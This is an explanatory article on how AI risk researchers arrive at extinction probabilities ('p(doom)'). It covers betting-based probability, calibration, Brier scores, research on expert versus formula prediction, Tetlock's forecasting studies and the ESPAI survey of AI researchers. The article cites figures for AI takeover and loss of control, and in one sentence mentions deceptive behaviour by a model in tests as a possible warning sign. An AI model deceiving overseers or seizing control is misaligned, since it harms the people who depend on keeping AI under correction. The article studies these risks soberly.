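# How AI risk researchers reach their probability estimates: intuition, analogy and explicit models

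## What is being estimated, and by which methods

AI risk researchers often state the dangers they study as probabilities. Their shorthand is p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Some people reach this number through an overall judgment, some by comparison with past cases and some through a written calculation. Someone who hears "10%" usually cannot tell which method was used. The exact event and the deadline also vary from person to person.

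The practice reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it is under, and argued that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability for that outcome.

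The probability came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Going by the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Hubinger replied 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also called the risk from existing models low, GDN Online reported, and did not explain how AI would wipe people out. Other insiders were vaguer. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post by Samuel Marks, another team lead at Anthropic, who wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which covers more than extinction, and gave no probability. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction.

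Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that stating a probability implies expertise, and that no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Two days later Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She has a point about the figure's origin, since Hubinger's post shows no calculation. But she misstated his deadline as 2030, which is roughly Coxon's date, while "the next decade" runs to 2036. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, has said that anybody who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Scribner (2026) quotes the remark from a CNN interview in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

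### A probability for something that has never happened

Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with the chance of rain or of dying in a plane crash, which forecasters can estimate by counting past cases in long records. AI has never caused human extinction, so there are no past cases to count. If a probability had to be a frequency, no one could estimate p(doom).

A probability can also be read as a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces this reading to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1847 and gives Bruno de Finetti's later definition, which is based on betting. If a ticket pays £100 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, your probability for the event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, divided by £100. Someone whose probability is 10% would buy or sell at £10. The definition also applies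 to events that have never happened before.

Nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The usual solution is to ask people what price they would consider fair for such a bet, whether or not they ever place it.

A person's prices also have to fit together. Suppose someone gives extinction 10%, permanent loss of human control without extinction 15%, and "one or the other" only 20%. With tickets that pay £100, a bookmaker can sell them the two separate tickets for a total of £25, buy the combined ticket from them for £20, and keep £5 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and they call beliefs that rule it out coherent. Coherence is a weak requirement, though. Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear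 holocaust. Both men can be coherent. Beyond coherence, de Finetti's followers ask only that people revise their beliefs properly when new evidence comes in.

The main argument for giving a number anyway is that words are too vague. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter warns that uncertain words such as "could" and "might" are treacherous. Coxon's "could kill us all" would be true even if the chance were one in a million, whereas Hubinger's ">10%" would be false, so a reader can disagree with it. Spiegelhalter regards probabilities as constructions from judgment and often doubtful assumptions, not as descriptions of anything in the world. *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, replies that the same is true of just about any area of mathematics. *Understanding Subjective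 Probabilities* defends such numbers by comparing them to guesses about the temperature of a room. The writer cannot tell 21 degrees from 23 but is very sure it is not 15, so the guess still carries information. The analogy is weaker for AI risk, because people learn to judge temperature by checking against thermometers.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The closest we can get to measuring the accuracy of forecasts is to compare them with a record of outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for her other percentages. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

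Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether an AI model will pass each of ten exams by December, and it passes two. Ana gave every exam a 20% chance. Ben gave 60% to the two that the model passed and 10% to the other eight.

| | Score on each of the two passes | Score on each of the eight failures | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Ben | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.04 |

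Ana is perfectly calibrated because she said 20% and 20% came true. Ben is not, because everything he put at 60% happened and nothing he put at 10% did. But Ben knew more about the exams, and his Brier score reflects that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mention this as a reason why some philosophers consider calibration a poor measure of beliefs. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25.

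Neither measure works for forecasts of human extinction, since nobody would be left to score them if it happened. If humanity still exists in 2036, a forecast of 10% will score 0.01 and a forecast of 1% will score 0.0001, a trivial difference on a single question.

### Capability, timing and catastrophe

AI forecasts come in three kinds, which differ considerably in how well anyone can check them. A capability forecast concerns what AI systems will be able to do, such as whether any model will score above 80% on a named test by the end of next year. A timing forecast concerns when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing every job as well as a person can. A catastrophe forecast concerns how much harm will follow. Only capability forecasts have reached their deadlines often enough to test a forecasting method. Most timing forecasts about the largest milestones are still unresolved, and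 extinction forecasts have the problem just described.

A catastrophe forecast with a deadline usually includes an implicit forecast of when dangerous systems will arrive. Since Hubinger rates today's models as low-risk, most of his 10% has to come from systems that do not exist yet and would have to arrive before 2036. Someone who agreed with him about how dangerous those systems would be, but did not expect them until 2050, would give a far lower figure for the coming decade, and readers could mistake this disagreement about timing for one about danger.

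### What counts as doom

Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The usual term for the last outcome is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but never again decide their own future.

Paul Christiano's answers show how much a probability depends on what is being estimated. Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, published a set of probabilities in 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lays them out. The table lists three of them alongside Hubinger's figure and one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

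| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (2026) | AI kills all humans | next ten years | over 10% |
| Amodei (2025) | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | 25% |
| Christiano (2023) | most humans die | within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano (2023) | AI takes over | none | 22% |
| Christiano (2023) | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

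A journalist could fairly report Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on whether doom means most humans dying, an AI takeover, or any ruin of humanity's future. The 20% includes 11 points from takeover and 9 from other things that powerful AI might bring on, such as more destructive wars. The 46% includes the 22% for takeover, those 9 points, and 15 more for all the other ways of ruining the future. These figures also assume that people try to prevent the worst. For takeover by AI systems that humans themselves build, Christiano said 15% all things considered, but about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it.

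Shendruk's essay defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%, but his wording for the 25% figure, given in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), is vague and does not mention extinction. Christiano's most recent statement has no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

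Forecasting studies often ask about milder outcomes too. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humans within five years. That is about 800 million deaths, and humanity could recover from it. A coherent forecaster must give a catastrophe of this size at least as high a probability as sudden extinction, and may give it one many times higher.

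Estimates also cover different periods. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position. Other forecasts run to 2100. If the risk were the same every year, which is unlikely, a 10% chance over ten years would imply about 54% by 2100, and a 10% chance by 2100 would imply only about 1.4% over the next ten years.

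### Five ways to reach a number

An unaided estimate is a probability that someone gives as an overall judgment, without stating a calculation. The estimate in Hubinger's post is an example, at least as he published it. Outsiders see only the probability, though the person may have thought about the subject for years and may be drawing on folk heuristics, which are rules of thumb that researchers share but have not tested or written down as a model.

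Reasoning from a reference class starts with a set of past cases and uses their frequency as a first guess. An analogy does much the same with a single case, such as what happened to other apes once humans became more intelligent than them. The hard part is choosing the class. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, puts the chance of a first occurrence at 1/(N + 2) after N trials without one. AI research has gone on for 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, without ending humanity. If each year is a trial, applying the rule to each of the next ten years in turn gives about a 12% chance that humanity ends in that time. Using the roughly 300,000 years our species has survived gives about 0.003%. The two figures differ only because of the choice of class, and neither should be adopted as an estimate.

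Decomposition means splitting the event into conditions, estimating the probability of each one given the earlier ones, and multiplying the results. Someone might give 80% to superhuman AI arriving by some date, 50% to its having harmful goals if it arrives, and 25% to its killing everyone if both conditions hold. The product is 10%. A critic who would put harmful goals at 90% can change that one input and get 18%.

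A simulation model is a program that represents a process, such as how quickly AI companies add computing power and how much that speeds up their research. Modelers seldom know the inputs exactly, so they give each one a range, run the program thousands of times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and count how often each result comes up. The output is usually a spread of dates for some milestone, so these models bear on timing much more than on danger.

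Trend extrapolation continues a measured series at its past rate. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every six months, it will grow twentyfold in a little over two years. This arithmetic is easy to check, but the forecaster still has to judge whether the doubling will continue and whether the series measures what matters.

Decomposition, simulation and extrapolation are all explicit models, meaning written procedures that turn stated inputs into a probability or a date, so that other people can change an input and see what happens. These models still rely partly on intuition. The 50% and the 25% in the example above are unaided estimates, and so are many of the ranges that go into a simulation. In AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, an anonymous alignment researcher combines a trend with intuition when asked how likely AI is to master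 certain skills. The researcher says that many related problems have already been solved by "the big blob of compute", a folk heuristic, and expects developers to use a hundred or a thousand times more computing power within a few years. "That would already get me to 80%," the researcher says. Anyone can look up the growth in computing power, but the step from a thousandfold increase to 80% is the researcher's judgment.

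### Who gets asked

Studies of these forecasts mostly recruit superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes both groups as having distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions whose answers were known fairly soon. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record.

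Three projects supply much of the evidence. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that 169 forecasters from both groups went through four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write rationales that improved other people's forecasts. In 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts questioned authors at leading AI conferences for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

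## What research on expert judgment found about intuition and formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with written formulas for almost a century, mostly in predictions about patients, prisoners and students. Less was at stake than in forecasts of AI risk, but the researchers could check within a few years which predictions were right.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison of expert judgment with a formula to 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess checked 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age and number of earlier offenses, and counted the ones that experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the prisoners' prospects. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on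 parole, but Burgess's tally was far better at predicting who would fail. The tally also produced a prediction for every parolee, whereas the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

By 1954 there were about 20 studies of this kind, and the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in a book. He distinguished clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in their head, from mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. Grove and Meehl later concluded that the rule was at least as accurate as the people in every study.

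In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled studies of health and behavior and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction. In Grove and Meehl's earlier count of 136 studies from the same literature, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were nearly tied in the other 64. The formula therefore almost always did about as well as the clinicians or better, even though the clinicians usually had more information and never had less. Neither training nor experience made much difference to the clinicians' accuracy.

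### Why crude formulas do well

Even a crude formula can predict better than experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. Dawes put each student's entrance test score, college grades and the selectivity of their college on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the professors' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison.

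The table gives correlations for this case and three others. For "random weights", Dawes and a colleague chose whether each fact counted for or against, then picked at random how much it counted. "Fitted weights" are the weights that worked best on one set of cases, applied to new cases.

| Prediction task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
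| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades of the same students, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did better than the judges in every row. Dawes's explanation is that experts know which facts matter, and in which direction, but are bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the individual features the same doctors had recorded did predict it.

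Inconsistency is part of the problem with expert judgment. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a separate formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians, and in 26 cases the formula was more accurate than the clinician. Each formula was based entirely on that clinician's judgments, but it always treated the same facts in the same way.

The last two columns help show how elaborate a model should be. Fitted weights were better than equal weights only for the 861 patients, by far the largest sample. Ten weights fitted to 90 students reflect both students in general and the quirks of those 90, and the person fitting them cannot tell which is which. In statistics, bias is the error from a formula too rigid to match the real pattern, and variance is the error from a formula so flexible that another sample would have produced a different one. Using equal weights avoids variance but introduces some bias.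 According to Dawes, fitted weights become worthwhile at around 15 or 20 cases per variable.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has used the same reasoning to defend rules of thumb. He and Daniel Goldstein studied one called "take the best", which uses only the most reliable clue that separates two options. To guess which of two German cities is larger, you might check whether only one has a top-league football team and, if so, choose that city without considering other clues. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on 20 data sets. It picked the right option 71% of the time on new cases, compared with 68% for multiple regression, the standard method of fitting weights, even though regression had fit the original cases better. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton later argued that ignoring information helps when cases are few and the future is unlike the past.

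Both descriptions fit AI, so this work supports simple models of AI progress over ones with dozens of adjustable settings. It supports the folk heuristics that AI researchers use much less. Gigerenzer and his colleagues checked "take the best" against known answers, and nobody has done that for "the big blob of compute" as a guide to danger. When nobody can measure the outcome, Dawes suggests picking the factors that probably matter and weighting them equally. That could help someone rank AI systems from less to more worrying, but not determine whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

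### Political experts and simple extrapolation

AI risk researchers' work is closer to forecasting world events than to predicting grades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of such forecasting for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing it or staying about the same after an election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Collins summarizes the results in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

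The experts were barely more accurate than a method that gave each of the three possible outcomes a probability of one third, though they were far more accurate than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. A rule that assumed the recent past would continue was more accurate than the experts, and formal time-series models were far more accurate than they were. Experts also did badly when they were nearly certain. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not. This is a reason to be equally wary of Yampolskiy's 99.99% and of estimates that put the risk at practically zero.

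Simple extrapolation did well in Tetlock's results, but they give no basis for choosing which trend to extend. People who dismiss the danger could extend humanity's record of surviving every year so far, but someone else could just as well extend the growth in AI capabilities. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a debate about the book, also warns that sophisticated algorithms tend to work well until they fail.

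Accuracy did vary with how the experts thought. Tetlock contrasted hedgehogs, who organized everything around one big idea, with foxes, who drew on many smaller, sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes were more accurate and better at changing their minds. After a surprise, they revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, given what they had said beforehand, compared with only 19% for hedgehogs.

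These findings are easy to overstate. Collins relays an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible options, which made random guessing look better. Experts got no credit for ruling out absurd answers, such as growth of a million percent. They were also filling in an anonymous survey with nothing at stake. Tetlock has complained, in Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, that people wrongly think he considers subject experts useless. He claims that on some kinds of question they know less than they think.

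### When an intuition deserves trust

Some experts do have excellent intuitions. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgment. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy.

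An expert's intuition can be accurate even if the expert can't explain the cues behind it. Nurses in one study could spot infections in newborn babies before the blood tests came back positive, and at first could not say how. So Hubinger's estimate can't be discredited just because his post doesn't include a calculation. But the nurses had watched many babies fall ill, and had found out within days whether they were right.

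AI capabilities improve in a fairly regular way. For years, models trained with more computing power have tended to score better, and someone who has trained many of them may well have a good sense of what the next one will do. The arrival of a major milestone is harder to predict because it depends on investment, politics and discoveries as well as technical trends. Extinction may have reliable warning signs, but no one has been able to learn what they are. A researcher might regard deceptive behavior in a test as one, and might be right, without ever having seen such behavior lead to a catastrophe.

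Feedback follows the same order: plenty for capability forecasts, little for timing and none for extinction.

Alignment researchers get quick feedback on other things, such as whether a training method stops a model from lying in an experiment, but Kahneman and Klein would not expect that skill to carry over to estimating the chance of catastrophe. They note that auditors can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and they think such uneven skill is normal among professionals. Their conditions give no reason to treat an unaided estimate of catastrophe as expert intuition, however much the person knows about AI. The conditions also don't show that the estimate is too high, and a critic's feeling that 10% is absurd doesn't meet them either.

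Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs before it can replace judgment, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. The formulas in the 136 studies had measurable outcomes and many similar cases. An explicit model of AI catastrophe has neither, and nobody has shown that such a model is more accurate than intuition. Its advantage is that other people can inspect it.

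Kahneman and Klein may be too pessimistic about long-range forecasting. They cite Tetlock's experts as evidence that long-term political prediction is impossible. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same group says these results undercut the common belief that accuracy always declines as forecasts look further ahead. However, they had deliberately picked things that change slowly and rarely, whereas AI has been changing quickly and often.

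### What made forecasters more accurate

Tetlock's first study measured how accurately experts forecast when nobody pushed them to do better. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, paid for a tournament to find out how accurate people can be when they try. Five research teams competed on questions about world politics and economics, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won.

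The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions, which let it measure what improved accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues credit training in how to avoid common biases with a gain of about 10%. A passage in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* describes this training as a tutorial that took about an hour to read and improved accuracy over a whole year. Working in teams or prediction markets instead of alone added roughly another 10%. The project also put the top 2% of each year's forecasters, the original superforecasters, into elite teams. They stayed just as accurate the following year, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky.

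People erred more by reacting too little to news than by reacting too much. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) later found that the most accurate forecasters in the tournament updated often and in small steps. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2022) used software to analyze forecasters' written reasons. The best forecasters were more likely to compare the question with similar past cases and to set out opposing considerations and then reconcile them, much as Tetlock's foxes had done.

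The largest gain, 35% over a plain average, came from better ways of combining forecasts. Part of the method was to move the average further from 50%, because each forecaster has only some of the available evidence and tends to be too cautious. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%, and would turn an average p(doom) of 10% into 1.2%. The Good Judgment Project could tune the size of this adjustment against hundreds of known outcomes. It would be unwise to apply it to extinction forecasts, because there are no outcomes to tune it against.

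These results are hard to apply to AI risk for other reasons too. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that most questions asked about events between a month and a year away, and that the organizers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. The tournament therefore offers little evidence on whether superforecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, or forecast a decade ahead. Tetlock told a class (Edge transcript, 2015) that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days out as ordinary forecasters were 80 days out. He said that on questions five years out, hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance, and those who do are no more accurate than simple extrapolation.

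The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, at least on short-range questions. ForecastBench, a running comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 100 points to a perfect forecaster and 50 to someone who always answers 50%. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best specialized AI systems score 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. The two groups answered different questions, and the scores were statistically adjusted for difficulty.

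### Does splitting a question help?

Decomposition, or breaking a question into smaller ones, has often improved estimates of quantities. In 1975 J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues asked people for numbers that few would know, such as how much Polaroid film Americans used in a year. People who answered a series of smaller questions came closer than people who guessed the total directly. Donald MacGregor reviewed this research in 2001 and recommended decomposition mainly for quantities that people are very uncertain about.

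Splitting a question into detailed scenarios can make experts' probabilities inconsistent. Around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up. When he asked directly, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the possible futures into scenarios with different election results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness. Collins reports that the probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

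The likely reason is that a detailed story makes an outcome easier to imagine, so forecasters give each one a little too much probability. Rescaling the probabilities to total 1 did not restore the foxes' accuracy, which fell to the level of the hedgehogs'. People who add up the probabilities of many separate ways AI might destroy humanity risk making the same mistake. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of necessary conditions, as Joe Carlsmith did in a well-known estimate of AI risk, can instead make the estimate too low, because every further condition lowers the product unless the forecaster raises the other probabilities to allow for it.

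### Old predictions about the arrival of AI

Predictions about AI itself should provide more direct evidence, but old ones are hard to score. One reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, is that many forecasters worded their claims too vaguely for anyone to judge them later.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known attempt to assess predictions about AI. They examined 257 public statements about the future of AI, going back to the 1950s, and found 95 that gave a usable date for human-level AI. The dates were scattered over many decades, but more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as those still open. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and for some years people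 cited this as evidence that AI researchers had no special insight into timing.

That last finding came from a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person reached their prediction, and they agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the people by occupation, it found that researchers working on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. This could mean that they knew more, or that people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it.

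## Probabilities given without a stated model

Katja Grace leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the longest-running survey of AI researchers' predictions. Respondents give probabilities and dates without having to explain them, so most of the answers are unaided estimates. Grace's team also randomly varies the wording of questions to measure how much it affects the estimates.

### How ESPAI works

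In 2023 the team contacted everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid people to take part and sent many reminders. 2,778 people responded, 15% of those contacted.

Everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. For the first, they assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they estimated how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents saw that wording,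 some saw a version with a 100-year limit, and others saw a version that gave humans' inability to control AI as the cause. Because the team assigned the versions at random, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

### Medians of 5% and 10%

The median answer was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other. The 10% question was the one about losing control, according to a commenter on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a page for betting on the next survey's result.

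That result is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to ruin humanity's future, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine, as Tetlock's detailed scenarios for the breakup of Canada seem to have done. Rounding may also have exaggerated the difference. If many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can double the median.

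The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of very high answers raises the mean without moving the median. The mean was 16.2% for the plain version, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for the 100-year version. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

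AI Impacts considers the 5% robust because it hardly changes with the wording. It has also been stable over time, with a median for "extremely bad" of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Another explanation for this stability is that people say 5% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. AI Impacts itself worries that people unused to probabilities might say 5% when 0.01% would express their view better.

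Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys provides a partial test. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between them, and respondents moved their date for machines outperforming humans at every task 13 years earlier, but the median risk stayed at 5%. A common reason for concern is that people won't have enough time to prepare, and on that view the risk should have gone up, though someone could reasonably believe that AI will come sooner and be no more dangerous. If anything, the mean for "extremely bad" fell, from about 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, according to another comment on Manifold.

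In 2026, about two years after asking the questions, AI Impacts released the results of the fourth survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the forecast dates for advanced AI seem to have moved closer again.

Other surveys get very different results because they ask different questions. An earlier poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that experts gave about a one in three chance to advanced AI turning out "bad" or "extremely bad", which covers much more than extinction. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. This is consistent with ESPAI, since someone can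 put extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening. Policy preferences are just as hard to convert into probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but a person might favor that at a 2% risk or oppose it at 20%.

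Even forecasting specialists can misstate what a number refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally gave 23% as the experts' probability for a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that this scenario best matched events, and their average answer was 23%. This differs from the probability of the scenario, because a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the text after a critic noticed the error.

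### Two questions, 69 years apart

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from ESPAI's questions about timing. The team asked one group when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same question about every *occupation*. Both groups had to say when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone would choose to do it.

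In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do the same for every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues call this surprising and list several possible causes, but don't claim to know the answer. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't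 mention, such as physical work. They may also have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction not to.

The answer format also had a large effect. Half of the respondents received a set of years and gave a probability for each, while the other half received a set of probabilities and gave a year for each. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 34 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

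Differences of this size suggest that most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because it would only measure each of the conflicting answers more precisely. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about other answers. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after it could do everything better, and thezvi thinks it would be vastly better from the first day. This objection depends on how much "vastly" adds to "better and more cheaply", so it's a weaker example than the 69 years.

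Any risk estimate with a deadline depends partly on when dangerous systems arrive, so uncertainty about that date makes the estimate less certain too. The same person could give a lower risk for this century with the 2116 forecast in mind than with the 2047 one, without changing her opinion about how dangerous the technology is.

### Who answers

Of the researchers AI Impacts invited, 15% responded. AI Impacts defends this rate as normal for a survey of this size, citing an analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect around 10%. The response rate matters less than whether the people who answered think differently from those who didn't.

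In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano asked critics how large they thought the response bias could be, and gave an example in which researchers who worry about the risk are three times as likely to respond. In that case, if 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, only 18% of all invited researchers would do so, and the median would probably drop below 5%. Another commenter suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and paying each more, perhaps $100, which might reduce the bias at a lower cost.

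AI Impacts has good reasons to think the true bias is much smaller. People couldn't tell from the invitation that the survey would cover extinction, and hardly anyone left when they reached those questions, since about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Women, who tended to expect less extreme outcomes, took part at about two thirds of the usual rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher risk estimates than others.

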